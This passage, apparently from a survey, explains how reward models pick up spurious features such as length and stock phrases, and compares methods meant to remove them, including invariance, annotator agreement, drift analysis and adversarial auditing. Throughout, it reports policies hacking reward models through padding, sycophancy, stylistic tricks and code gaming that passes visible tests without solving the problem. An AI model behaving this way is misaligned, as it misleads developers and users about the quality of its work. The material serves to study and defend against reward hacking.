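The same paper includes a harder test, in which the spurious feature is strongly predictive. The researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 per cent of the chosen responses in a dialogue dataset and to 20 per cent of the rejected ones. If they added it independently to each response, exactly one response had the phrase in 68 per cent of pairs, and the chosen response was the one with the phrase in 94 per cent of those. In that case, the phrase provided about 0.46 bits of information about the label, more than length does in the numerical example.

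For the test pairs, the researchers added the phrase to 30 per cent of all responses, whether chosen or rejected. They compared the results with those of models trained and tested without it:

| Reward model | Accuracy without the phrase (%) | Accuracy with the phrase (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.6 | 59.2 | 11.4 |
| InfoRM | 70.8 | 66.8 | 4.0 |
| CausalRM | 72.3 | 70.6 | 1.7 |

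In 42 per cent of these test pairs, exactly one response contains the phrase. A model that always chose that response, and otherwise performed as before, would lose about nine points. The ordinary model lost more than that, so the phrase probably also kept it from learning other things. InfoRM lost less than half as much as the ordinary model. It did about as well as two methods that were given the phrase as a known spurious feature. Those methods, one of which is Wang and colleagues', scored 66.7 and 67.1 per cent.

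This is the best evidence that compression helps against a strong spurious feature, but the argument from bits does not predict it. The phrase takes few bits to store and predicts the label well, so an ideal bottleneck would keep it. Something else in the training must have limited its influence, perhaps the random noise in the representation or the single pass through the data. Removing the information penalty on CausalRM's causal part lowered accuracy on this test only from 70.6 to 70.1 per cent, although it lowered the average on four other datasets by 4.1 points. Removing the penalty on the non-causal part instead lowered accuracy on this test to 63.9 per cent. The paper does not report a reversed version of the test, in which people really want answers to begin with the phrase and a method that still played it down would be wrong.

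On mathematics, compression seems to have removed some of the reward model's sensitivity to wrong final answers, which people wanted it to keep. The researchers took correct solutions and replaced only the final answer with a wrong one. The score fell in 65.0 per cent of cases with the ordinary reward model and in 86.1 per cent with CausalRM, but in only 29.1 per cent with InfoRM. InfoRM had been nearly as good as the ordinary model at choosing between whole solutions, so it must have relied more on other signs of a correct solution, perhaps the reasoning steps, which were unchanged.

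The weakness then appeared during policy optimization. A language model trained with InfoRM went from answering 66.9 per cent of problems correctly to 48.0 per cent, while one trained with the ordinary reward model answered 67.8 per cent correctly. The InfoRM-trained model often stopped without giving a final answer in the required form, and sometimes wrote only the code for finding the answer.

The penalty on information may have been too high for this task. The researchers ran InfoRM with a penalty weight of 0.1, which Miao and colleagues recommend based on tests on conversations. CausalRM's penalty had a weight of 0.001, so if both programs count information in the same way, InfoRM penalized each bit a hundred times as heavily. A lower weight might have preserved the final answer, but a developer would need to know that final answers matter to recognize that the weight was too high.

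## What does agreement across annotators and data sources identify?

InfoRM and CausalRM pool preference pairs, although the pairs usually come from several websites, annotation teams or time periods. If spurious correlations differ between those sources, a developer who knows each pair's source can look for features that predict choices in the same way in every source.

### One predictor for every source

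Suppose a program learns to recognize cows from photographs taken in two countries. The cows stand on green pasture in 80 per cent of the photographs from one country and 90 per cent of those from the other. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to show that a program trained on all the photographs together may learn to identify cows by the grass, and then miss a cow on a beach. Unlike the link between cows and their shape, the link between cows and grass varies between the countries. Shuffling the photographs together, a common practice, destroys the evidence of that difference.

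Their method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), looks for a representation on which one predictor is the best possible in every environment. The representation $\Phi$ reduces each preference pair to some features, and the predictor $w$ converts those features into a probability for each choice. If $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, IRM solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e$$

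To check the constraint, one could train a separate predictor on the same features for each source. The representation fails if the best predictor differs between sources. A representation that keeps no features can pass, because guessing works equally well in every source, so IRM selects the most predictive representation that passes.

Now divide the numerical example into two sources. Under the accuracy account, the more accurate response wins 75 per cent of the time in both, while the longer response wins 80 per cent of the time in source 1 and 90 per cent in source 2. The best Bradley–Terry weights are:

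| Features used | Best weights in source 1 | Best weights in source 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Length | 1.39 | 2.20 |
| Accuracy and length | 1.10 and 1.39 | 1.10 and 2.20 |

Accuracy alone is the only informative choice that gives the same weights in both sources. IRM therefore drops length, even though length is the better predictor in each source. Under the length account, the longer response wins 85 per cent of the time in both sources, while the more accurate response wins 80 per cent of the time in the first source and 70 per cent in the second. The weight on accuracy falls from 1.39 to 0.85, so IRM drops accuracy. Splitting the table by source distinguishes two accounts that the pooled table could not.

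The exact problem is hard to solve, because every candidate representation requires a search for the best predictor in each source. Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty. They multiply the model's scores by a number $s$ and measure how quickly the loss in each source changes as $s$ moves away from 1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{ds} R^e(s\,\Phi)\Big|_{s=1} \right)^{2} \right]$$

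If the scores have the right scale for a source, rescaling them slightly barely changes the loss. A model with a weight of 1.10 on accuracy has no penalty in either source. A model with the pooled weight of 1.73 on length is overconfident in source 1 and underconfident in source 2, and the squared slopes of its loss under rescaling add up to about 0.015. Because length predicts choices so much better, $\lambda$ has to exceed about 20 before the best model that uses only accuracy beats the best model that uses only length. Fresh pairs from the same two sources are a poor guide to setting $\lambda$, since a model that keeps length will always predict them better.

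### When nobody has labelled the environments

A developer who doesn't know which division of the data matters may still have other records, such as the date of each comparison. Lin and colleagues, who proved that preference labels alone cannot identify the genuine features, also showed when such records make it possible to identify them. Their method, ZIN, learns a rule $\rho$ that sorts examples into environments using only the extra information $Z$. It searches for the division under which the model's features look least stable, while training the model to be stable under it.

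Two conditions determine whether this works. Let $H(Y \mid X)$ be the uncertainty about the label $Y$ that remains once $X$ is known.

1. Once the genuine features $X_v$ are known, no division based on $Z$ provides further information about the label: $H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v)$ for every $\rho$.
2. For each spurious feature $X_s^k$, at least one division reveals that its relation to the label varies: $H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, \rho(Z)) \ge C$ for some $\rho$ and some positive $C$.

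Lin and colleagues prove that these conditions are sufficient under further assumptions, including that every feature carries some information about the label that the others lack. They also show that each condition is necessary for their method, which discards genuine features if the first fails and keeps a spurious one if the second fails.

In the accuracy account, once length is known, knowing the source as well reduces the remaining uncertainty from 0.610 to 0.595 bits. The difference is small, but about 200 pairs from each source would usually be enough to distinguish 80 from 90 per cent. That figure assumes the developer is testing length in particular. A search over thousands of possible features would need more data, because some would appear to vary by chance.

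The first condition rules out many convenient records. Lin and colleagues warn against using anything that directly affects the label or results from it. A judge's stated confidence is unsuitable because it results from the choice. The judge's identity is unsuitable if judges have different standards, because it would then help predict the choice even when accuracy is known. The date might be suitable if language models became wordier over time while the judges' standards stayed the same.

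ZIN performed well when its conditions held. In a simulation where the spurious correlation changed halfway through the period, ZIN was given only the time of each example and reached an average test accuracy of 87.5 per cent, compared with 87.6 per cent for IRM, which was given the true environments. Another task was to recognize smiles in photographs of faces, with gender as the spurious feature. ZIN's worst test accuracy rose from 47.6 per cent with one extra attribute, such as whether the person wore glasses, to 67.3 per cent with seven. IRM, which was given each person's gender, reached 75.0 per cent.

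A third task was to identify land cover from satellite data, including in Africa, which the training data left out. ZIN scored 66.1 per cent when it used location to form environments and 62.5 per cent with climate, compared with 58.3 per cent for ordinary training. Lin and colleagues think the score was lower with climate because climate breaks the first condition, since it helps to predict what grows in a place. None of these tests used preference data.

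### Recovering what every annotator uses

Ng and colleagues treat annotators as the sources. In their setting, a response has $n$ hidden features, and each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of some of them plus noise. For example, if one annotator uses features 1 to 4 and another uses features 3 to 5, they share features 3 and 4. Under the conditions of the paper's theorem, a program can recover the shared features without a surrogate, but only as a group, not individually.

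Apart from the weighted sums, the theorem makes four assumptions:

- The distribution of an annotator's rewards determines the parameters behind it, as is true of a normal distribution.
- The hidden features vary in enough different ways across responses. If two features always moved in proportion, for instance, this would fail.
- Annotators' weights also vary in at least $n$ independent ways, so a large number of hidden features requires many different weightings.
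- Among annotators who use the same set of features, the weights vary so freely that no fixed combination of those features cancels out, except by a coincidence of probability zero.

The theorem also starts from noisy numerical rewards, whereas preference data record only choices.

Features that all annotators share may still be spurious, so a corollary adds the two conditions described earlier, that every annotator uses all the genuine features and that no spurious feature is used by every annotator. Ng and colleagues call both conditions necessary because a program cannot in general recover a feature that people ignore, and a spurious feature that all annotators use "would be indistinguishable from a true causal one".

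Adding annotators makes it less likely that they all share a bias, but also less likely that they all share a legitimate preference. Suppose each annotator independently has a 90 per cent chance of being swayed by length and a 99 per cent chance of paying attention to accuracy. With 20 annotators, there is a 12 per cent chance that all of them use length and an 82 per cent chance that all of them use accuracy. With 50, those chances fall to 0.5 per cent and 61 per cent. One annotator who never checks facts is enough to remove accuracy from the shared features. Keeping only shared features also discards any preference that only some annotators hold, whether or not it is a bias.

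When the designer has a surrogate, Ng and colleagues define the genuine features as those that are statistically independent of it. All their experiments use a surrogate. In the numerical example, accuracy would fail this definition if length were the surrogate, because the more accurate response is also the longer one in 67.5 per cent of pairs.

On artificial data, the recovered features and the true ones predicted each other with an average $R^2$ of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect. In a second experiment, each question included an answer suggested by the user. During training, the researchers added "Yes, you are right." to 80 per cent of the preferred responses when the user's suggestion was correct, and to 20 per cent of the rejected responses when it was wrong. They then varied how closely the phrase tracked correctness in the test data. Their method's worst accuracy was 63 per cent, compared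 with 47 for an ordinary reward model and 54 for the method of Wang and colleagues, which also uses a named attribute. In a similar test on shoe reviews, where praise went with mentions of colour and complaints with mentions of size, the worst accuracies were 60, 31 and 34 per cent respectively.

### A bias that everyone shares

IRM and the theorem about shared features define agreement differently. If each annotator is a separate environment, a feature's fate depends on how its influence varies:

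| Influence of the feature | IRM | Recovery of shared features |
|---|---|---|
| Equally strong for every annotator | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Present for every annotator, but stronger for some | Drops it | Keeps it |
| Present for some annotators only | Drops it | Drops it |

Suppose all annotators like longer answers, but some like them much more than others do. IRM can detect this variation and drop length, while the other approach keeps length because every annotator uses it. But if all annotators care about accuracy and some care more than others, IRM drops accuracy for the same reason. A developer's choice between the two methods therefore depends on an assumption about whether people's reasons or their biases vary more in strength.

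Both methods keep a bias that is equally strong everywhere. In the mixed account, judges respond to accuracy and length, with weights of 1.10 and 1.73. Suppose those weights hold in two sources that differ only in how the language models write. The more accurate response is also the longer one in 60 per cent of pairs in source 1 and 75 per cent in source 2. A reward model that uses both features has the same best weights in both sources, so it satisfies IRM's constraint. If the developer removes length, the more accurate response wins 70.5 per cent of the time in source 1 and 79.5 per cent in source 2, so the best weight on accuracy alone differs between the sources. IRM therefore has to keep length to satisfy the constraint.

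In this case IRM has worked correctly, since length does influence the judges in both sources. Agreement between the sources shows that this influence is stable, but not that the judges would endorse it. Adding more sources with the same bias would make length look more trustworthy.

### Invariant reward models

Several methods for training reward models are called "invariant", but they differ in what they hold constant and in what the designer has to provide.

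In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) train a reward model on preference labels from one domain, such as English, for use in another where they have only unlabelled text, such as Korean. During training, a second network learns to measure the distance between the reward model's internal representations of the two domains, and the reward model is adjusted to shrink that distance. Averaged over three languages and three Reddit forums, accuracy in the unlabelled domain rose from 62.1 to 66.1 per cent. With ten labelled safety comparisons and about 130,000 unlabelled examples of the same kind, accuracy rose from 84.5 to 92.0 per cent.

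This method transfers preferences and was not designed to remove spurious features. Wu and Choudhury prove that the error in the new domain is at most the error in the labelled domain plus a multiple of the distance between the two domains. The proof assumes that one reward function is correct in both domains and that the labels follow it, so any bias in the English labels counts as correct. If answers are about equally long in both languages, the training does not discourage the model from carrying a length bias from English into Korean.

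It could also suppress a genuine feature. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that matching feature distributions can impose the wrong kind of invariance, because genuine features may be more common in one environment than another. For example, if the Korean answers contained more errors than the English ones, representing accuracy would increase the distance between the domains, so training would tend to suppress that representation.

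Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, propose a method based on groups, in the mathematical sense of a set of transformations that one can combine and reverse. They treat lengthening a response, shortening it or rewriting it in another tone as such transformations, and they want the reward to stay the same under all of them. In practice, their program computes features for each response and penalizes the squared correlation between those features and the reward, along with a term that depends on how far the two responses in a pair differ on those features.

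Someone therefore has to specify the features. Ye and colleagues measure length by counting characters, and variety of vocabulary by dividing the number of distinct words or word fragments by the total. They ask GPT-4o to rate sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness, and their program also measures sentiment. Helpfulness is a surprising inclusion, because most developers want a reward model to favour helpful answers. If the penalty covers every feature on the list, as their description suggests, it discourages the reward model from tracking helpfulness as GPT-4o rates it.

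Ye and colleagues built the resulting model on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. It scored 87.8 per cent on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for an ordinary reward model of the same size. On another benchmark, RM-Bench, its scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, while an ordinary model's scores correlated strongly with length. Its average accuracy there was 71.0 per cent, slightly ahead of the best rival's 70.1. On the hardest of the benchmark's three levels, it reached 46.9 per cent, which is below chance and below one rival's 53.0. Removing the correlation with the named features was evidently not enough for the model to judge the hard pairs well.

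### Mixing the models that write the responses

Developers can also vary their sources before any reward model sees the data. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, examine a cheap way to make preference pairs without a judge. A large language model and a small one from the same family answer each prompt, and the developer simply labels the large model's answer as preferred. Any habit that distinguishes the two models then helps to predict the label. If the large model shows a habit in a fraction $p_L$ of its answers and the small one in a fraction $p_S$, someone who looked only at that habit could guess the label with accuracy

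$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_L - p_S|$$

For example, if the large model uses bullet points in 70 per cent of its answers and the small one in 20 per cent, bullet points predict the preferred answer 75 per cent of the time. Adding more prompts does not reduce this figure. These formatting differences can also vary by subject, so a marker that seems uninformative over a whole dataset may reliably predict the preferred answer on mathematics questions.

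When the answers come from many models, the models' habits partly cancel out, because the model that uses more bullet points sometimes writes the preferred answer and sometimes the rejected one. Curci and colleagues prove that a habit's average advantage disappears if the habit is unrelated to quality across the pool of models. They acknowledge that this advantage remains if stronger models also tend to write longer answers.

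The share of pairs in which the preferred answer was longer varied widely. It was about 82 per cent with two sizes of Qwen3, 87 per cent with two sizes of Gemma 2, 48 and 44 per cent with two pairings of OLMo 2 models, and 55 per cent in an existing dataset that drew on many models and used an AI judge. In the OLMo 2 pairings, the models' answers still differed in other ways. In one of two examples using school mathematics problems, formatting alone perfectly separated the large model's answers from the small one's.

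Curci and colleagues trained language models directly on these preferences, without a separate reward model. For a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the many-model dataset raised the average score on four tests by 4.8 points, while the datasets made from a single pair lowered it by 0.1 points on average. To separate the effects of variety and the judge, the researchers also drew answers from nine models and ranked the models by their general test scores. Three of the four language models they trained this way improved more than with single pairs, including one that gained 2.0 points instead of 0.8. The fourth gained slightly less than with single pairs, and all four gained much less than with the dataset that used a judge.

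This is some evidence that a developer can weaken spurious features without naming them. Curci and colleagues say that nobody could list all the relevant habits in a large and varied dataset, and their remedy does not require a list. But mixing works only on habits that belong to particular models. It would not remove a judge's preference for long answers, because that preference affects pairs from every model in the pool. Mixing also pools the data, so a developer who wants to apply IRM later needs to record which model wrote each response.

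### Do real sources differ in the right way?

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested IRM on text classification. They created spurious features in three ways. They made the label influence a word in the text, gave the label and the word a common cause, or selected examples in which a feature and the label tended to agree. They applied each method to book reviews, news articles and film descriptions, for nine set-ups in total. In each, the spurious correlation was stronger in one training environment than in the other, and was reversed in the test data. On the reversed data, IRM beat ordinary training in all nine set-ups, by 7 to 58 percentage points. On data like the training data, it did worse by 2 to 12 points because it had given up a useful predictor.

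When Grunenwald and colleagues made the correlation equally strong in both environments, IRM had no difference to detect and behaved like ordinary training. Even a small difference often helped, and larger ones generally helped more.

Another of their tests is closer to preference data, because the spurious feature had a meaning of its own. The researchers inserted "Morgan Freeman" mostly into positive film reviews and "Adam Sandler" mostly into negative ones. With a moderate penalty, IRM relied on the names somewhat less than ordinary training did, and test accuracy was about the same (74.5 per cent, compared with 73.9). With a penalty ten times as large, IRM relied on the names much less, but accuracy fell to 70.4 per cent. The larger penalty also reduced accuracy on the original reviews, which had no inserted names, from 75.9 to 71.6 per cent, so it had removed something useful as well.

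In all these experiments, the researchers knew the spurious feature and built environments in which its strength differed. A developer looking for unnamed features has to use existing sources, for which the evidence is less encouraging. Grunenwald and colleagues report that IRM had no consistent advantage over ordinary training on WILDS, an earlier benchmark of naturally occurring differences between datasets. Another study found limited benefits when it treated genres of writing as environments, and larger ones when the researchers constructed environments that differed in a known bias. In all their tests, Grunenwald and colleagues trained only a final layer on top of a fixed language model, and they caution that IRM may behave differently when training changes the whole network.

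Preference data contain some useful variation. Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes are favored on Reddit and disfavored in HH-RLHF, and the figures for Qwen, Gemma and OLMo show that the link between length and the preferred answer can change a great deal with the choice of models. But those sources probably differ in other ways. People on Reddit may want jokes that users of an assistant do not, in which case IRM would discard a preference that is genuine on Reddit. To use the comparison, the developer has to know that the intended standard is the same in both sources, which is ZIN's first condition.

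Sources can also be less independent than they look. Two datasets with different names may both take their labels from AI judges, and Curci and colleagues cite evidence that such judges respond to length, formatting and how closely a response resembles their own writing. Human annotators may share a bias because they work under the same conditions. The earlier calculation, in which 50 annotators almost certainly included somebody indifferent to length, assumed that each was swayed independently. If a company pays all 50 by the comparison and they all skim as a result, length will almost certainly survive. Adding annotators who have time to read would break the pattern, but someone would first have to suspect that haste is the cause.

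## Does optimizing a policy reveal which features are spurious?

If every annotator skims, comparing annotators will not show that haste made them favour long answers. But a language model trained against the resulting reward model may soon write answers so long that the problem is obvious. Policy optimization tends to find whatever raises the score most easily, so a developer could run it for a while, see which features of the responses have changed, and treat those features as possibly spurious. OpenAI found its goblin problem in roughly this way, although only after users complained.

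This approach doesn't need a list of biases in advance, but it does need a way to tell whether a feature has grown because people want it or because the reward model overvalues it.

### What happens under pressure

Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the best-known experiment on over-optimization in 2022. Like the later InfoRM simulation, it used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold score eventually fell while the smaller reward model's score kept rising. According to *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026), the main finding was that larger reward models delay this decline but do not prevent it.

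One remedy is to collect new labels once the policy has changed. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), using a gold model with 7 billion parameters, reward models with 70 and 160 million, and a policy with 410 million. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions and the gold model labelled them. The researchers then trained a new reward model and optimized the policy again. Over-optimization tended to shrink from round to round, and the final gold score was much higher when each reward model was trained on the pairs from all rounds so far. For most variants the gains diminished after three rounds, and all variants still showed a little over-optimization after the fourth.

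New labels probably help because they supply overlap, meaning examples in which length and accuracy vary separately. A policy that has learned to pad writes longer responses that are no more accurate, and labels on those responses isolate the effect of length. But the gold model also defines quality in this experiment, so if it scored responses higher for being longer, more rounds would not correct that.

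Optimization can also expose features that direct tests miss. Tiwari and colleagues studied process reward models, which score each step of a piece of reasoning. When they rephrased or padded solutions to mathematics problems without changing the logic, the scores of two leading models usually changed by less than 0.1, which might have suggested that style hardly mattered. They then trained small language models on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, using only a process reward model's score. The score rose above 0.9 out of 1, while accuracy stayed below 4 per cent. Tiwari and colleagues attribute about 43 per cent of the rise in score to style. One reward model encouraged elaborate but flawed reasoning, and the other encouraged very short answers with little substance. The researchers needed an answer key to see the failure, because the training would have looked successful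 from the score alone.

### The law of drift

A short calculation shows how much a developer can learn from the drift alone. Suppose training reaches the exact optimum of the usual objective, which rewards a high score and penalizes distance from the reference model. The policy is then the reference model with each response reweighted by the exponential of a multiple of its score:

$$\pi_t(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,t\, r(x,y)}}{Z_t(x)}, \qquad t = \frac{1}{\tau}$$

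Here $Z_t(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $t$ measures the optimization pressure. At $t = 0$ the policy is the reference model, and $t$ grows as the penalty $\tau$ shrinks. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to work backwards from a policy to its reward.

Let $f$ be any feature of a response, such as its number of words. The derivative of $\log Z_t$ with respect to $t$ is the average score, so

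$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\pi_t = \pi_t\,\big(r - \mathbb{E}_t[r]\big) \quad\text{and therefore}\quad \frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_t[f] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[f\,(r - \mathbb{E}_t[r])\big] = \mathrm{Cov}_t(f, r).$$

During optimization, a feature's average value on any prompt changes at a rate equal to the feature's covariance with the score across the policy's current responses. The formula does not include the intended standard, so it is the same for genuine and spurious features.

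In the numerical example, the fitted reward model gives 1.10 points for accuracy and 1.73 for length. Suppose half of the reference model's responses are accurate and half are long, independently of each other:

| Pressure $t$ | Accurate responses (%) | Long responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 75 | 85 |
| 2 | 90 | 97 |

Optimizing a policy against the reward model raises length faster than accuracy. This drift would be the same whether length or accuracy were the spurious feature, because the reward model is the same in both cases. A developer who treats the fastest-changing feature as spurious relies on the assumption behind EIIL, that the stronger predictor is the spurious one.

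Drift is an imperfect guide even to what the reward model rewards. A feature can drift without being rewarded if it is correlated with one that is. Suppose the reward model gives length no weight, but 67.5 per cent of the reference model's responses are either accurate and long or inaccurate and short. At $t = 1$, 75 per cent of responses are accurate and 58.75 per cent are long. Conversely, a feature that hardly varies across the policy's responses will hardly drift, however large its weight. If a policy solves 4 per cent of problems, the variance of its accuracy is about 0.04, compared with 0.25 if it solves half. This may partly explain why the small models in the AIME experiment changed their style but did not get better at mathematics.

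By the same law, true quality $f$ rises while its covariance with the score is positive, and over-optimization begins when the covariance turns negative. This can happen because length can keep increasing after accuracy nears its maximum. Suppose length follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and each unit of length adds 1.73 points to the score but lowers quality by a tenth of the value of an accurate answer. Quality then rises until $t$ is about 1.3, and by about 2.6 it is lower than at the start. The score rises throughout, so the developer needs some other signal to notice the decline.

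### Signals from the training run itself

Some methods use the training run itself to look for spurious features. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents R2M, which keeps updating the reward model while the policy trains. The reward model receives the policy's hidden states, the internal activations the policy computes for each response. After each round, R2M labels the highest-scoring response to each prompt as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected, then trains the last part of the reward model on these pairs. An extra loss term widens the gaps between scores.

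The labels in these pairs come from the reward model's own scores. Suppose the highest-scoring response is long and inaccurate, and the lowest-scoring one is short and accurate. If the reward model is a weighted sum of accuracy and length, a training step on this pair strengthens the existing error by raising the weight on length and lowering the weight on accuracy by the same amount.

The hidden states may still contain useful information. Huang and colleagues found that responses with the same preference label had more similar hidden states than responses with different labels, especially in the deeper layers. But this similarity also reflects the labels' biases. R2M improved the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model judges answers, by 5.2 to 8.0 per cent. After a statistical correction for length, the gain was 2.9 to 6.1 per cent, so longer answers may account for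 some of the original gain.

Another available signal is the policy's behaviour before training. Miao and colleagues measure how far responses have moved from that starting point, using the compressed representation inside InfoRM. They compute the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the representations of responses from the language model before policy optimization. For a later response with representation $s$, they compute the squared Mahalanobis distance:

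$$D^2 = (s - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (s - \mu)$$

This distance is larger for shifts in directions where the original responses varied little. If the original representations follow a normal distribution, $D^2$ follows a known distribution. The method flags a response if, under that distribution, a distance at least as large would occur less than 1 per cent of the time. The indicator is the share of responses flagged, which stayed low early in training and then rose sharply in tests with four language models. Responses that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward model lay far from the original ones, while other responses stayed close.

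GPT-4 worked from a list of known behaviours, including excessive caution, off-target answers, and verbose or repetitive text. The indicator can be computed without that list, but the evidence for it comes from features people had already named. The pattern also seems to depend on InfoRM, because outliers in an ordinary reward model were more scattered and did not reliably indicate exploitation.

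In a simplified case, the distance grows even when training is going well. Suppose the score is a weighted sum $w^{\top}s$ and the representations are normally distributed. The exponential reweighting then moves their mean by $t\Sigma w$, which is a distance of

$$\sqrt{(t\Sigma w)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(t\Sigma w)} = t\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma w}.$$

This equals the rise in the average score, measured in standard deviations of the original scores. A rise due to accuracy looks the same as one due to length. InfoRM calculates its score with a small neural network, so the real indicator can contain more information, and the separation that Miao and colleagues observed suggests that it does.

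They also subtract a multiple of the distance from the reward during training. Without this penalty, InfoRM lost more often than it won on harmlessness prompts for two of the four language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B, when compared with an ordinary reward model that used the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. With the distance penalty, InfoRM won 33.9 per cent of these comparisons and lost 27.1 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, and won 42.1 per cent and lost 18.8 per cent for Llama3-8B. Staying close to the original responses is sensible when most of them were acceptable, but it also discourages good responses of a kind that the original model rarely wrote.

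Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, look for a change in balance. Their preference model compares responses along three dimensions that it learns from preference pairs. These correspond roughly to helpfulness against verbosity, factual accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness. During training, a controller calculates each dimension's share $\alpha_l$ of the variance in scores among the policy's responses, and compares the shares with those at the start:

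$$\mathcal{D}(t) = \sum_{l} \alpha_l^{(t)} \log \frac{\alpha_l^{(t)}}{\alpha_l^{(0)}}$$

Here $t$ counts training steps. If the three shares start equal and one grows to 80 per cent while the others shrink to 10 per cent each, $\mathcal{D}$ is about 0.46. When $\mathcal{D}$ passes a threshold, the controller lowers the weight of the dimension whose share grew, raises the weights of the others, and strengthens the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

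The controller can work without being given a list of spurious dimensions because it corrects any large imbalance. If the policy began to solve problems that had been too hard for it, its responses might differ mainly in accuracy, and the controller would reduce the weight on accuracy. It could also fail to correct a spurious feature that nearly every response already has. Umer and colleagues expect variance to concentrate on a dimension that the policy exploits, which is plausible while only some responses exploit it. But in the table of accurate and long responses, nearly every response is eventually long. Length's share of the two features' combined variance falls from 50 per cent to about 25 per cent, and a controller of this kind would increase the weight on length.

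The full method had a length-corrected win rate of 56.5 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 41.9 per cent for similar training with an ordinary reward model, and its answers were 15 per cent shorter. Two earlier training methods that used the same kind of preference model reached about 39 per cent, with longer answers, so the gain appears to come from the new training procedure. That procedure also puts the three dimensions on an equal scale at every step, so these comparisons do not show how much the controller contributed.

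### A second reward model

A developer can also ask whether another reward model agrees with the score. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a policy to find responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores badly. Its reward is

$$r_1(x, y) - \lambda\, r_2(x, y)$$

as long as $r_1$, the score from the reward model under test, is above the average for the starting policy's responses. Otherwise the reward is much lower. The researchers set $\lambda$ to between 8 and 12, so a bad score from the second model counts for much more than a good score from the first.

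They keep the responses on which the disagreement is unusually large. Without human labeling, they turn each one into a new preference pair, in which it is the rejected response and an ordinary response with an above-average score is the chosen one. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, train a new reward model and repeat the search. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeds.

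Bukharin and colleagues also tried ordinary optimization. They trained policies against three leading public reward models, using only the score, for three times the training length that gave the best results. When they paired responses so that the reward model scored one higher, human judges preferred the other in only 18 to 24 per cent of cases, compared with 79 to 100 per cent with the second model. In a simulation, the policies trained on the score alone often wrote good responses with minor quirks such as excessive formatting. A developer would want to find spurious features like these, but they did not make the responses clearly worse.

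Disagreement is informative only when it is extreme. In the simulation, its correlation with the gold score was −0.05 among ordinary responses and −0.70 among responses from the search. With the retrained reward model, policies improved for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary one, but in the simulation their best quality was only slightly higher. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

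Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their search can miss a response that all the reward models wrongly score highly. Under the law of drift, while $r_1$ stays above its threshold, a feature rises only if its covariance with $r_1$ is more than $\lambda$ times its covariance with $r_2$. Suppose both reward models learned from the same hurried annotators and give length a weight of 1.73. With $\lambda = 10$, the search gives length a weight of 1.73 − 17.3, or about −15.6, so it favours short responses and moves away from the bias that the two models share. In the simulation, the two reward models had learned from the same pairs in a different order, so they probably shared most of the biases in the labels.

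The search can also mistake a useful feature for a spurious one. If only the model under test had learned to recognize accuracy, the search could label accurate responses as rejected in the new pairs. The human judgements suggest that such errors were uncommon in these tests, but a developer would need similar judgements to know whether the same is true for another pair of reward models.

### Ground truth and known failures

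Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train a detector that reads the reward model's internal activations. A policy tries to raise the score without triggering the detector, and the detector learns from the policy's attempts. Its examples of genuine quality are preferred responses from the original data that also pass a check against some ground truth for the task. For examples of exploitation, it uses the policy's responses with a high value of

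$$S = (1 - C)\,G.$$

$G$ is the amount by which the policy's response outscores the one the judges preferred, divided by the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses. $C$ compares the direction from the rejected response to the preferred one, in the activations, with the direction from the rejected response to the policy's response. It is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. A policy's response therefore counts as an exploit if it scores much higher than the preferred response and lies in a different direction from the rejected one.

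This rule could catch some padding. Suppose the activations recorded only accuracy and length, on equal scales. If the preferred response was both more accurate and longer, a response that was only longer would have a $C$ of about 0.71, and a high enough score would give it a large $S$. If the preferred response was only longer, $C$ would be 1 and $S$ would be zero, however long the policy's response became. The direction comes from the labels, so it includes any bias in them, and only the check against ground truth can correct for that bias.

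After this contest, the researchers use the detector in ordinary policy optimization, multiplying each score by a power of the detector's estimate of how likely the response is to be genuine. They tested the method on sycophancy, length and code gaming (passing the visible tests without solving the programming problem). The table gives results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. They measured sycophancy by whether the model abandons correct answers when a user disagrees, and the helpfulness scores come from the same experiment.

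| Training | Sycophancy (%) | Helpfulness | Length (tokens) | Code gaming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
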